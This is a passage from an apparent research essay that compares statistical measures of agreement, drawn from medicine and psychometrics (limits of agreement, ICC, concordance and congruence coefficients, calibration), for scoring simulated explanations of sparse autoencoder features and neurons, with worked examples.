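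In Bland's blood glucose example, readings from a finger-prick device and a laboratory had a correlation of 0.98. Plain limits of agreement put the device between 2.06 millimoles per liter below the laboratory and 2.78 above it, a range too wide for low readings and too narrow for high ones. Bland therefore fitted one line to the differences and another to the size of the scatter around the first line, and used both to compute limits that change with the glucose level. At an average reading of 5, the limits are about −0.1 and 1.9, so the device mostly reads too high. At 20, they are −6.1 and 2.1, so it may read far too low.

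A simulator that underestimates strong activations would produce the same pattern, and neither r nor a single pair of limits of agreement would show where the errors are. Only the second remedy is much use for sparse autoencoder features, because their activations are usually zero, and zero has no logarithm.

### Which value belongs on the horizontal axis

Bland and Altman plot the difference between each pair of readings against their average to check whether the differences depend on the level. They meant the plot only as a check on assumptions. In *Agreed Statistics* (2012), they wrote that it had produced more arguments than anything else they had written. Other researchers kept telling them that when one method is an accepted standard, its readings should go on the horizontal axis instead.

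*Comparing methods of measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1995) explains why it is misleading to plot the difference between two methods against the standard method's reading. If a standard reading happens to be too high, its point moves right, because the reading is on the horizontal axis, and down, because the difference is the new reading minus the standard. Errors in the standard therefore create a downward slope by themselves. If the two methods have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the difference and the standard is $-\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$ even when the bias is the same at every level. For 200 people whose blood pressure was taken at the finger and at the arm, ρ was 0.83, so the formula gives −0.29. In the actual data, the difference had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading, 0.44 with the finger reading and 0.17 with their average, so the direction of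 the apparent trend depends on which of these is on the horizontal axis.

Krouwer (2008), in *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2*, argued instead for plotting differences against X when X is a reference method. *Bland-Altman methods for comparing methods of measurement and response to criticisms* (Mansournia, Waters and colleagues, 2021), which Bland and Altman co-wrote, dismissed Krouwer's criticism and an earlier one by Hopkins as "scientifically delusive". They objected partly that Hopkins had used the method to validate a model, which is a different question from whether two instruments agree. Scoring an explanation looks much more like validating a model than comparing two instruments.

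Borga (2022), in *Investigating the agreement between methods of different precision*, shows that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The plain average is the right choice when both methods are equally precise. When they are not, Borga replaces it with a weighted average of the readings a and b,

$$\frac{s_B^2\, a + s_A^2\, b}{s_A^2 + s_B^2}$$

where $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are the variances of the two methods' errors, so that the more precise method gets more weight. If b has no error at all, $s_B^2$ is zero and the expression reduces to b. Bland and Altman are then right about a standard instrument that makes errors of its own, and Krouwer is right about one whose errors are negligible.

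Plotting the differences between two methods against their averages can hide a real trend in the bias. Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022) argue that the Bland-Altman method, which relies on this plot, should not be used when one of the two methods is almost free of error. They simulated a nearly exact instrument and a noisy one that read 7 units plus 0.75 times the truth, so the noisy one was about right at 25 and 5.5 too low at 50. Regressing the differences on the averages gave a flat line, as if the bias were the same everywhere. When they regressed the differences on the nearly exact readings instead, they recovered an offset of 5.4 and a slope of 0.79, close to the simulated values. They found a similar contrast in real data from a smartphone app that estimates a meal's calories from a photograph, compared with a dietician who weighed the food. The app looked nearly unbiased when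 the differences were plotted against the averages, but plotting them against the dietician's figures showed that it overestimated light meals and underestimated heavy ones.

Taffé and colleagues conclude that researchers should abandon limits of agreement in such cases. Bland says in *When one method of measurement is a "gold standard"* that the limits still work, because they show how far a new reading is likely to be from the standard. They can both be right. In the simulation, the mean difference would correctly estimate the average true bias over the whole sample, about −2.4, but not the bias at 25 or at 50.

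### Explanations have an exact standard but no common unit

At the start of their 1986 paper, Bland and Altman distinguish comparing two methods, neither of which is certainly correct, from calibration, where a researcher measures known quantities with a new method and compares the results with the true values. They set calibration aside, but scoring an explanation belongs in that category, because running the subject model on the same text always gives the same activation, apart from rounding. A regression of the predictions on the true activations therefore doesn't suffer from the flattening that Altman and Bland complained of in 1983. When two peak flow meters disagree, either may be wrong, but a gap between a prediction and an activation always comes from the explanation, the simulator or the conversion of units.

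Even with an exact standard, a downward slope in the plot doesn't necessarily mean that the predictions should be stretched. Predictor B from the previous section predicted 4 for true activations of 2, 4 and 6, so its differences are 2, 0 and −2. They form a steep downward line when plotted against the true activations. But the activations on those three tokens average 4, so stretching the predictions would increase the squared error. Plotted against the predictions, the differences show no trend. The first plot is useful for checking how the simulator does on strongly active tokens, and the second for checking how far to trust a prediction of 4.

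Cesana and Antonelli (2023), in *Bland and Altman agreement method*, find a related effect in the simulation Hopkins used to argue against Bland and Altman. Hopkins had calibrated the new method by regression, which gave its readings a smaller variance than the standard's (134 versus 178). This difference in variance alone produces an expected correlation of −0.28 between the differences and the averages. A simulator calibrated by regression would show the same spurious trend.

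The lack of a shared unit weakens the clinical argument more than the exact standard does. Limits of agreement are calculated from differences, and subtracting a simulator's raw ratings from activations is meaningless when the two are in different units. Bland and Altman mention a similar case in medicine. A depression score of 21 means something only if we know which questionnaire produced it, and scores from different questionnaires are not interchangeable.

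When two methods use different units, Bland and Altman recommend regressing the old method's readings on the new one's, using the line to predict an old reading from a new one, and reporting a 95% prediction interval. On simulated data where limits of agreement could also be calculated, the interval extended 2.85 on either side of the prediction, close to the limits of −2.92 and 2.80. Altman and Bland acknowledge in *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement* that in 1973 Westgard and Hunt had already called the correlation coefficient "of no practical use" for comparing methods and proposed prediction intervals from regression.

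The objection about scale therefore has little force against correlating raw ratings with activations. The half-caliper readings are dangerous because somebody might mix them with the full ones, but nobody mixes simulated ratings with activations. The objection applies in full once a calibration step, such as OpenAI's, has turned the ratings into predicted activations.

Bland and Altman concede that correlation gives some evidence about whether two methods measure the same underlying quantity, though not about whether one can replace the other. Someone asking whether a feature responds to "words beginning with w" mostly wants to know whether the explanation and the feature track the same thing, so it matters little that r measures association rather than agreement. The clinical argument does apply if someone wants to use predicted activations in place of real ones, because they need to know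 whether the two are interchangeable.

The complaint about significance tests mostly doesn't apply to feature explanations. Readings from two blood-pressure monitors are bound to be related, but an explanation may be wrong, and some score close to zero or below it. Finding that r is above zero is therefore informative, but only slightly, because with 1,600 tokens a correlation of 0.05 would pass the usual test if we could treat the tokens as independent.

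The newborn example applies best to feature explanations, because a simulation score of 0.85 can also leave large errors on particular tokens, even after the best possible conversion of units.

### A difference plot for a mostly silent feature

Suppose we convert a simulator's ratings into the units of an SAE feature and plot the predicted minus the true activation against the true activation. The plot would look very different from Bland and Altman's cloud of points for the peak flow meters. Most tokens have a true activation of zero, so they form a single column at the left edge. Neither the predicted nor the true activation can be negative, so every point in that column lies at zero or above, and those above zero are false alarms. The few active tokens lie to the right. Those for which the simulator predicted zero fall on a straight line sloping down from the origin, because the difference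 is then minus the true activation.

With the average on the horizontal axis, the false alarms would lie on a line rising from the origin and the complete misses on a line falling from it, with all other points on or between the two. The plot would look like a typical case of scatter that grows with the level, but its outer edges would consist entirely of mistakes about whether the feature fires.

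Limits of agreement computed from such data can be badly misleading. Take 1,000 made-up tokens:

| Number of tokens | True activation | Predicted activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The mean difference is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the limits are about −1.4 and 1.4, and 98% of the differences lie inside them. These limits look narrow for a feature that fires at 5, even though the simulator missed a third of the activations and a third of the activations it predicted did not happen. Every error is either 0 or 5 in size, so none is close to 1.4.

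Adding another 1,000 silent tokens, all correctly predicted as 0, shrinks the limits of agreement to about −1.0 and 1.0, although the simulator does no better on the tokens where the feature fires. The correlation stays at 0.66. In the clinical case, the choice of people changed r but not the limits, because the meters' errors were about the same size at every level. Here the size of the error depends on whether the feature is active, so the limits are less stable than the correlation.

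Computing the differences separately for silent and active tokens reveals errors that cancel out in the overall bias. In the example, the overall bias is zero, but the mean difference is 0.05 on the silent tokens, because of a few false alarms, and −1.7 on the active ones, because of a few misses.

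## Consistency, absolute agreement and the scale of measurement in psychometrics

Psychologists often compare ratings that have no natural unit, so their problem is closer than the doctors' to scoring explanations. When two examiners mark essays out of ten, for example, the meaning of a 7 depends on each examiner's habits. Psychologists have therefore had to decide which differences between raters count as disagreement, and they use several coefficients that differ in which ones they count.

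### A rater who always scores two points high

Suppose two examiners mark the same five essays:

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First examiner | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Second examiner | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The correlation is 1. If the school only wants to give a prize for the best essay, the second examiner's extra two points make no difference. But if the pass mark is 5, the first examiner fails two essays that the second one passes.

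The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has a form for each situation. It treats a mark as the sum of the essay's quality, the examiner's general leniency and some leftover error. It then gives the essays' share of the variance:

$$\mathrm{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essays}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essays}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}} \qquad \mathrm{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essays}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essays}} + \sigma^2_{\text{examiners}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

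In the example, the variance between essays is 2.5, the variance between the examiners' averages of 5 and 7 is 2, and there is no leftover error. The ICC for consistency is therefore 1, and the ICC for absolute agreement is 2.5/4.5, or 0.56.

In 1979, Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss described six forms of the ICC, covering three study designs: each essay has its own examiners, a random sample of examiners marks every essay, or the examiners are the only ones of interest. Each design has one form for a single examiner's marks and another for the average of several. Their forms measured absolute agreement when the examiners were randomly sampled and consistency when they were fixed. In 1996, Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong separated the choice between agreement and consistency from the choice between random and fixed examiners, which brought the number of forms to ten. If a paper reported "the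 ICC" for these marks without naming the form, the value could therefore be either 1 or 0.56.

Even the consistency ICC is stricter than r, because it ignores a difference in level but is lowered by a difference in spread. If the second examiner had doubled every mark instead of adding two, r would still be 1, but the consistency ICC would be 0.8. Like limits of agreement, both forms of the ICC make sense for a simulator's ratings only after the ratings are converted into the feature's units.

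### Lin's concordance coefficient

The best-known coefficient of absolute agreement for two sets of numbers is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, presented it as a measure of how closely pairs of readings fall on the 45-degree line through the origin, where both readings are equal. In the notation used for predictions and activations above, and with $s_{pa}$ for their covariance, the formula is

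$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2 s_{pa}}{s_p^2 + s_a^2 + (\bar{p} - \bar{a})^2}$$

Since the covariance equals $r s_p s_a$, the CCC is r multiplied by a bias-correction factor:

$$\mathrm{CCC} = r \times C_b \qquad C_b = \frac{2 s_p s_a}{s_p^2 + s_a^2 + (\bar{p} - \bar{a})^2}$$

The factor $C_b$ is 1 if the two lists have the same mean and standard deviation, and smaller otherwise. Predictor A, which exaggerated the activations and added a constant, has an r of 1 and a $C_b$ of 0.78, so its CCC is 0.78. Predictor B, which predicted only "on" or "off", has an r of 0.90 and a $C_b$ of 0.99, so its CCC is 0.89. Predictor B therefore ranks higher by CCC but lower by r.

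Parker, Scott and colleagues (2020), in *Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data*, explain that the CCC and the ICC coincide when the analysis treats the measuring devices as fixed. If the analyst leaves out the term for the systematic difference between devices, the result measures consistency instead. For the two examiners, the CCC is 0.56, the same as the ICC for absolute agreement, if we compute variances by dividing by one less than the number of essays, and 0.50 if we divide by the number of essays, as Lin did. With thousands of tokens, the difference is negligible.

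The formula is older than Lin's paper. Zegers (1986), in *A Family of Chance-Corrected Association Coefficients for Metric Scales*, arrived at it by a different route and noted that it was identical to a "coefficient of equality" that J. D. Jobson had proposed in 1976. Zegers's route makes it easier to see what the number means. The CCC can also be written as

$$\mathrm{CCC} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{s_p^2 + s_a^2 + (\bar{p} - \bar{a})^2}$$

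The denominator is the mean squared error we would get on average if we shuffled the predictions across tokens. A CCC of 0 therefore means that the predictions are no better than the same numbers in random order.

This comparison gives predictor A a CCC much higher than its R², which is only 0.13. R² compares A's errors with those from always predicting the mean activation. The CCC compares them with the errors from shuffling A's predictions, which are very large because the predictions are so spread out.

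The CCC and R² also respond differently to a narrower spread of predictions. For the earlier simulator with the right mean, the right spread and an r of 0.5, halving the spread of the predictions raises R² but lowers the CCC from 0.5 to 0.4. The CCC falls because it treats neither list as the truth. That makes sense for comparing two examiners, but an explanation is supposed to predict the activations. The CCC is therefore not simply a better version of r for this purpose, and R² is the more natural choice when the goal is small squared errors.

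The CCC has one practical advantage over r when predictions are constant. Constant predictions leave r undefined, but the CCC is 0 as long as the true activations vary, so researchers could include these cases when averaging over many features.

### Does the CCC escape the problem of range?

Greg Atkinson and Alan Nevill, two sports scientists, objected in 1997 that the CCC, like r, depends on the range of values in the sample. If the essays in the examiner example had varied twice as much, the first examiner would have given marks of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the second would have given two points more. The ICC for absolute agreement would then have been 0.83 instead of 0.56, even though the second examiner was just as lenient.

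Random error has the same effect. For the simulator in the previous section whose errors had a standard deviation of 1, the CCC falls from 0.89 on the texts with widely varying activations to 0.33 on the other texts. This drop is larger than the drop in r but much smaller than the drop in R².

Liao (2015), in *Quantifying an Agreement Study*, lists this among several common objections to agreement coefficients. Another is that they don't show how much error is scientifically acceptable. One of Liao's examples compares two laboratory tests of a product's potency on 32 samples, with concentrations from 10 to 800 units per milliliter. The CCC was 0.9989, but because the concentrations spanned an eighty-fold range, it would have been high even with fairly large errors. The errors were in fact modest, with all differences within about 10 or 11 percent, but a laboratory could not have determined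 from the coefficient alone whether they were small enough.

In another example, doctors wanted to replace an expensive scan with a cheaper one for measuring an angle in the kidney. The CCC for 52 kidneys was 0.81, which Liao says indicates very good agreement. But five of the pairs differed by more than 15 degrees, the threshold Liao used for a clinically meaningful difference.

*Statistical Tools for Measuring Agreement* (Lin, Hedayat and Wu, 2012) makes the distinction behind the criticism. It divides measures of agreement into "scaled" ones, such as the CCC, which depend on how much the samples vary, and "unscaled" ones, which do not. It covers both kinds and recommends neither for every purpose. One unscaled measure is the coverage probability, the chance that two readings differ by less than some tolerance. This works well for kidney angles, where doctors can name a tolerance, but it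 helps less with features.

Another option is to divide the errors by a fixed range. Zegers (1991), in *Coefficients for Interrater Agreement*, describes a coefficient of this kind, which John Gower proposed in 1971. It is one minus the ratio of the average absolute difference between two raters to the length of the rating scale. The result does not depend on how varied the rated objects are. But fixing the range does not help when the right answer is nearly always zero. In the previous section's example of 1,000 made-up tokens, a simulator missed ten of a feature's 30 activations and predicted ten that did not happen. If we use 5, the feature's maximum activation, as the length of the scale, Gower's coefficient is 0.98 for that simulator and 0.97 for one that predicts 0 for every token.

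Both r and the CCC depend on range, so that dependence is no reason to prefer r. A better reason to hesitate over the CCC is that it combines systematic and random error, which have different remedies. A CCC of 0.78 could come from an r of 1 and a $C_b$ of 0.78, as it does for predictor A, or from an r of 0.78 and a $C_b$ of 1. Lin and colleagues point out that calibration can usually fix a systematic shift easily, while random error is harder to reduce. Atkinson and Nevill (1998), in *Statistical methods for assessing measurement error (reliability)*, likewise want researchers to quantify both kinds of error and judge them against the measurement's purpose. Anyone who reports the CCC of an explanation should therefore also report r. Dividing the CCC by r gives $C_b$, the factor that a conversion of units might improve.

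### Four coefficients for four kinds of scale

r and the CCC are at opposite ends of a range of choices. r ignores both shifts and stretches of the predictions, while the CCC penalizes either one if it moves the predictions away from the truth. There are also coefficients that ignore only a shift or only a stretch. Frits Zegers and Jos ten Berge, two psychologists at the University of Groningen, derived all of these from one formula. Zegers and ten Berge (1983), in *Association Measures for Metric Scales*, start by asking which changes to the numbers would leave their meaning intact.

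Zegers and ten Berge distinguish four types of scale by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. Lengths are on a ratio scale, where we can multiply every number by a constant, as in converting meters to feet. Calendar years are on an additive scale, where we can add a constant, as in switching to a calendar that starts from a different event. Temperatures in Celsius are on an interval scale, which allows both changes, as in converting to Fahrenheit. Counts, such as the number of children in a family, are on an absolute scale, which allows no change.

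Their method first removes whatever is arbitrary. If the zero point is arbitrary, they subtract the mean from each list of numbers. If the unit is arbitrary, they divide each list by the square root of its mean squared value, so that both lists end up equally large. They then compare the resulting lists, $u$ and $v$, by their mean squared difference:

$$g = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } (u - v)^2}{\text{mean of } u^2 + \text{mean of } v^2} = \frac{2 \times \text{mean of } uv}{\text{mean of } u^2 + \text{mean of } v^2}$$

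The coefficient equals 1 when the lists are identical. Zegers and ten Berge chose the denominator so that reversing the sign of every number in one list reverses the sign of the coefficient.

The formula gives one coefficient for each of the four kinds of scale. In the ten-token example, the products of predictions and activations sum to 96 for predictor A and 48 for predictor B. The squares sum to 172 for A, 48 for B and 56 for the true activations.

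| Coefficient | What is arbitrary | Formula | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing | $2\sum pa \,/\, (\sum p^2 + \sum a^2)$ | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Additivity | Zero point | $2 s_{pa} \,/\, (s_p^2 + s_a^2)$ | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Proportionality | Unit | $\sum pa \,/\, \sqrt{\sum p^2 \sum a^2}$ | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Linearity | Zero point and unit | $s_{pa} \,/\, (s_p s_a)$ | 1.00 | 0.90 |
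| CCC, for comparison | Nothing | $2 s_{pa} \,/\, (s_p^2 + s_a^2 + (\bar{p} - \bar{a})^2)$ | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The linearity coefficient is Pearson's r. The proportionality coefficient is Tucker's congruence coefficient, which psychologists use to compare the results of factor analyses. It is also the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. For two raters, the additivity coefficient is the consistency form of the ICC. John Bartko had criticized that ICC because adding a constant to one rater's scores does not change it. Zegers and ten Berge reply that it is a proper measure of agreement whenever a constant difference between raters doesn't matter.

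In this example, B scores higher than A only on the identity coefficient and the CCC, which count errors in both level and unit. A scores higher on the coefficients that ignore either kind of error.

The table also shows that cosine can be higher than r, even though it ignores fewer errors. B scores 0.93 on cosine and 0.90 on r. Zegers and ten Berge prove that, in absolute value, cosine is never smaller than the identity coefficient and r is never smaller than the additivity coefficient. No such rule links cosine to r, because having means on the same side of zero adds to two lists' cosine but not to their r.

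### Who decides what is arbitrary

The formula gives no way to know which changes of scale are meaningless. According to Zegers's 1991 paper, W. W. Stine argued in 1989 that the type of scale determines which relationships between the scores are meaningful. Zegers replies that nobody can formally prove what type of scale a set of judgments is on, and that we have to decide based on why the judgments were collected.

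In his example, two teachers grade the same three papers. One gives 7, 8 and 9, and the other gives 2, 3 and 4. Their grades have an r of 1 and an identity coefficient of 0.66. If the grades only decide who gets first, second and third prize, the teachers agree perfectly and 0.66 is misleading. But if the pass mark is 6, they disagree about every paper, so the r of 1 is misleading. The grades are the same in both cases, so we can't choose the coefficient from the grades alone.

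Zegers's argument applies to feature explanations. Someone who wants to replace a feature's activations with predicted ones needs the right zero point and the right unit, so neither is arbitrary. Comparing how strongly the feature responds to different words doesn't require the right unit, but whether it requires the right zero point depends on what zero means for the feature.

### When zero means "off"

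An activation of zero means that an SAE feature adds nothing to the autoencoder's reconstruction. The unit of activation is much less meaningful, because doubling the length of the feature's direction and halving all its activations would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Subtracting a fixed vector from each reconstruction could also cancel a constant added to every activation, but the feature would then be active on every token, which defeats the purpose of a sparse autoencoder.

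In Zegers and ten Berge's terms, an SAE feature is therefore on a ratio scale. This favors cosine over r, because r treats the zero point as arbitrary. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on ten tokens and 0 on the other 990, and a simulator's predictions are all 0.5 too high. Then r is 1 and cosine is 0.74, even though the simulator predicted weak activity on 990 tokens where there was none. With 9,990 inactive tokens instead of 990, r would still be 1 but cosine would fall to 0.33.

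It is less clear whether the simulator should get the lower score. Zegers and ten Berge's formula assumes that both lists are on the same type of scale, so a simulated zero must also mean "off". But the simulated value is an average, so a simulator that gives a token a 95% chance of being silent and a 5% chance of activating at 10 predicts 0.5. If it does this on every silent token, cosine drops, perhaps more because of the simulator than the explanation. The case for cosine is therefore stronger when someone has checked that the simulator can produce values close to zero.

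### The credit cosine gives for a shared mean

Cosine has the weakness, which r lacks, of always being positive when both lists contain only positive numbers, even if the predictions have nothing to do with the truth. In Zegers's example for the identity coefficient, one teacher gives four papers 8, 8, 9 and 9, and another gives them 8, 9, 8 and 9. The teachers agree that all the papers are good but not at all about which ones are better, so the identity coefficient and cosine are both 0.997 while r is 0.

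Psychologists have also criticized Tucker's coefficient (cosine similarity) because it cannot be zero when both lists are entirely positive. SAE activations include many zeros, so their cosine with the predictions can be zero, but only if the simulator never predicts activity on a token where the feature is active. It can never be negative. One of Cunningham and colleagues' explanations had a correlation of −0.11, meaning that its predictions tended to fall when the activations rose, which cosine could not have shown.

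A simulator that predicts the same positive number for every token gets a higher cosine when the feature fires more often. If the feature has the same activation whenever it fires, this cosine equals the square root of the share of active tokens, which is 0.1 for a feature active on 1% of the tokens and 0.71 for one active on half of them. Tests that concentrate on strongly activating texts raise this share, so a cosine that is impressive on one set of texts can be no better than a constant prediction would get on another.

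Zegers's 1986 paper corrects the cosine by subtracting its average over all possible shufflings of the predictions, then dividing by one minus that average. The average is 0.34 for predictor A and 0.28 for predictor B, and their corrected scores are 0.97 and 0.90. A constant positive prediction scores 0, however often the feature fires, and predictions that run opposite to the truth get a negative score. The correction still penalizes a wrong zero point, so the simulator whose predictions were all 0.5 too high scores 0.72 on the 1,000 tokens.

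Zegers mentions as a drawback that reversing the signs in one of the lists changes the size of the corrected coefficient. That matters in factor analysis, where the signs are often arbitrary, but not for SAE features, whose activations are never negative. For these features, the corrected coefficient seems a better choice than plain cosine or r if the unit is arbitrary and the zero is not. A simulator that predicts 0 for every token still has no score, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

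### Neurons with negative activations

The argument for cosine is weaker for neurons and other directions inside a model. When a neuron's activations can be positive or negative, its usual level on text it doesn't respond to may not be zero, even though zero may still mean that the neuron contributes nothing. Suppose a neuron is at −0.5 on 990 ordinary tokens and at 5 on the ten tokens that its explanation describes. A simulator that predicts 0 on the ordinary tokens and 5.5 on the other ten correctly predicts when the neuron departs from its usual level and by how much. Its cosine is only 0.71, but its r is 1. Here r is the fairer score, because an explanation of what makes the neuron respond contains no information about its usual level of −0.5.

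Zegers's 1991 paper allows for such cases by letting the researcher subtract a reference point other than zero before computing the coefficient. For this neuron, cosine would be 1 if we measured activations from −0.5 and predictions from 0. But the researcher has to choose the reference point, and a neuron whose activations vary continuously may have no obvious resting level. Using each list's mean as its reference point avoids the choice and turns cosine back into r.

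## Fitting predictions to the feature's units

A defender of correlation can reply that neither the explainer nor the simulator receives a unit. In OpenAI's procedure, the explainer receives whole numbers from 0 to 10 instead of the feature's real activations, so it can't include the unit in its explanation. The simulator's prompt doesn't supply the unit either. The one that van der Ben and colleagues use, for instance, defines 10 only as very strong activation. A metric that penalizes a wrong unit would therefore penalize explanations for lacking information that the researchers removed.

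The unit is also easy to restore. Anyone who can run the subject model can calculate the slope and intercept that convert a feature's ratings into activations. It's much harder to predict which tokens activate the feature and how those activations compare with each other, which is mainly what correlation measures.

### Two ways to fit a line

Write the fitted prediction for token t as $c\,p_t + d$. If we set $d = \bar{a} - c\,\bar{p}$, the fitted predictions have the right mean whatever the slope, so there is no bias left. The mean squared error is then

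$$\mathrm{MSE} = c^2 s_p^2 + s_a^2 - 2 c\, r s_a s_p$$

The least-squares slope, $c = r s_a / s_p$, minimizes this error. The error is then $s_a^2(1 - r^2)$, so R² = r². For the wolf sentence, the slope is 0.31 and the intercept is −0.25. Each additional simulated point raises the predicted activation by about 0.31 units, and the rating of 6 for "Will" becomes 1.6, compared with a true activation of 2.0. R² for this sentence is 0.89.

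The factor r in the slope pulls the predictions towards the mean, so a token rated one standard deviation above average has a fitted activation only r standard deviations above average. Giving the predictions the same mean and standard deviation as the activations may seem more natural. This requires a slope of $s_a / s_p$, and the error is then $2 s_a^2 (1 - r)$, so R² = 2r − 1.

| r | R² after a least-squares fit, r² | R² after matching mean and spread, 2r − 1 |
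|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.40 |

The two results differ by (1 − r)², which is small for good explanations and large for poor ones. After matching, a simulator needs an r above 0.5 to do better than always predicting the mean, and many published scores are lower. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model had an average correlation of 0.451. Matching the mean and spread on each text would give it an average R² of about −0.10. OpenAI's claim that a score of 0.8 means the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior holds under either fit, at least on the texts used for fitting.

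Squaring an average correlation does not give the average R². Two features with correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 have an average r of 0.5, but their average r² is 0.41 rather than 0.25.

The r² that neuroscientists report for models of real neurons is also the variance explained after a least-squares fit. Pospisil and Bair point out that random variation between trials lowers this r², so a model that perfectly explains how a neuron responds can look poor. A feature's activations don't vary randomly between trials.

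### Which texts to use for fitting

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, attribute the least-squares formula to Bills and colleagues and apply it to neurons in image classifiers. For models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they fit the line on 10% of their test material and score the result on another 20%, or 10,000 images. On the first set, they run the classifier to get the true activations and the simulator to get the predictions. The line requires only the two means, the two standard deviations and r. They then use the same slope and intercept to convert the simulator's predictions on the second set. (For their main results, they instead tune the two constants to make the classifier behave as normally as possible when the predictions replace the real activations.)

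Fitting and testing on the same data makes the predictions look better than they are. This effect is small when fitting a single line to many tokens. If we shuffle the predictions over N tokens, the expected R² after fitting is 1/(N − 1), or about 0.001 for 1,000 tokens. But tokens from the same text resemble each other, and a sparse feature may fire on only a handful of them, so 1,000 tokens provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent measurements.

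Medical researchers routinely check for this problem. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Determinants of Moderate Heart Failure in Children* presents a model for predicting which children have the condition, and reports the slope from regressing the outcomes on the predictions, which should ideally be 1. The slope was 1.005 on the children whose data went into the model, 0.896 after a correction for overfitting, and 0.846 when the researchers predicted each child's outcome from a model built on all the other children. The lower slopes show that the predictions were somewhat too extreme for new patients, which was not apparent from the first slope.

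Least squares can fit a line that slopes downwards, so an explanation with an r of −0.3 gets an R² of 0.09 after fitting, even though its predictions tend to fall as the activations rise. A researcher who reports only the fitted R² should therefore rule out negative slopes. The best remaining line for this explanation is flat, which gives an R² of 0.

The fit also depends on the mix of texts, and tests of explanations include far more strong activations than ordinary text does. Medical statisticians have a similar problem with nested case–control studies, which include the patients who became ill but only a small selection of those who did not. According to *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, researchers have to reweight such samples to match the full group of patients before comparing the average predicted risk with the real event rate.

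The mix of active and silent tokens in the sample can change the fitted line a lot. In the earlier example of 1,000 made-up tokens, with 20 hits, ten misses and ten false alarms, a least-squares line maps the simulator's 0 to 0.05 and its 5 to 3.3. If we instead fit the line on a sample with equal numbers of active and silent tokens, and the simulator makes mistakes at the same rates, the line maps 0 to 1.3 and 5 to 4.9. Using this second line on ordinary text would predict an activation of 1.3 on nearly every silent token.

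### Matching the whole distribution

A line can only shift and stretch the predictions, while quantile fitting gives them the same distribution as the real activations. The researcher collects predictions and activations on the fitting texts, sorts each list, and pairs the lowest prediction with the lowest activation, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. The researcher then replaces each new prediction with the activation at the same position. For example, if a rating of 6 is higher than 99% of the ratings in the fitting set, it becomes the activation that is higher than 99% of the activations there. One attempt to rewrite part of a language model in natural language relies on this method.

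Quantile fitting ignores which token each value came from, so shuffling the ratings would produce the same conversion. It therefore does not make an unreliable simulator's predictions less extreme. The converted predictions have the same mean and spread as the activations, so R² is 2r − 1, where r is the correlation after conversion. This can differ from the original correlation if the conversion is curved. For ratings unrelated to the activations, R² is about −1, whereas a least-squares line gives about 0.

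Quantile fitting has an advantage when most activations are zero. If a feature is zero on 97% of tokens, the lowest 97% of the ratings become exactly zero, even if the simulator never gave a rating below 0.5. A least-squares line rarely gives exact zeros. On the original 1,000 tokens, it predicts 0.05 wherever the simulator predicted 0, so the feature appears slightly active on those tokens. Quantile fitting doesn't change these predictions, because they already consist of 970 zeros and 30 fives, like the true activations. The line still has the higher R², 0.43 compared with 0.31, because it predicts the average activation for each rating. Where the simulator predicted 5, that average is 3.3, although the feature never takes that value.

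A fitted line can also predict negative activations, which SAE features never have. In the wolf sentence, a rating of 0 would become −0.25. Replacing negative predictions with zero always brings them closer to the true activations.

Quantile fitting is ambiguous when many ratings are tied. If the simulator rates 99% of the tokens 0 but the feature is inactive on only 97%, some of the zeros are paired with positive activations, and the researcher has to choose a single value for all the zeros. The conversion above zero also depends on very few tokens. If the feature is active on only 30, no prediction can exceed the largest of those 30 activations unless the researcher guesses how the curve continues.

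OpenAI's released code stores ratings and calibrated predictions in a format that allows either kind of fit. Each simulation is labeled with its scale, and according to a comment in the code, different scales need not be linearly related. A calibrated simulation can include the original ratings, so a researcher can try another fit.

The code also keeps the simulator's probabilities for each token, and calibration changes only the possible values. In the code's own example, the simulator puts 10% on 0, 70% on 1 and 20% on 2. If the fitted conversion halves each value, the values become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the average falls from 1.1 to 0.55. Halving the average directly would give the same answer, but the order can matter when the conversion is curved. For example, squaring each value and then averaging gives 1.5, while squaring the average gives 1.21. Researchers who use quantile fitting should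 therefore report whether they converted or averaged first.

### How medicine separates ranking from calibration

Doctors use prediction models to estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a disease. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) distinguish two properties of such a model. Discrimination means predicting higher risks for patients who have the disease than for those who do not. Calibration means the predicted risks are right, so that about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have or develop the disease. They complain that researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination.

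Their example comes from a study of two million British patients, which compared two models, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, for predicting cardiovascular disease over ten years. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher predicted risk than one without it. It was 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, so NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better. But it overestimated the risks, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would qualify under QRISK2, and 206 under NICE Framingham.

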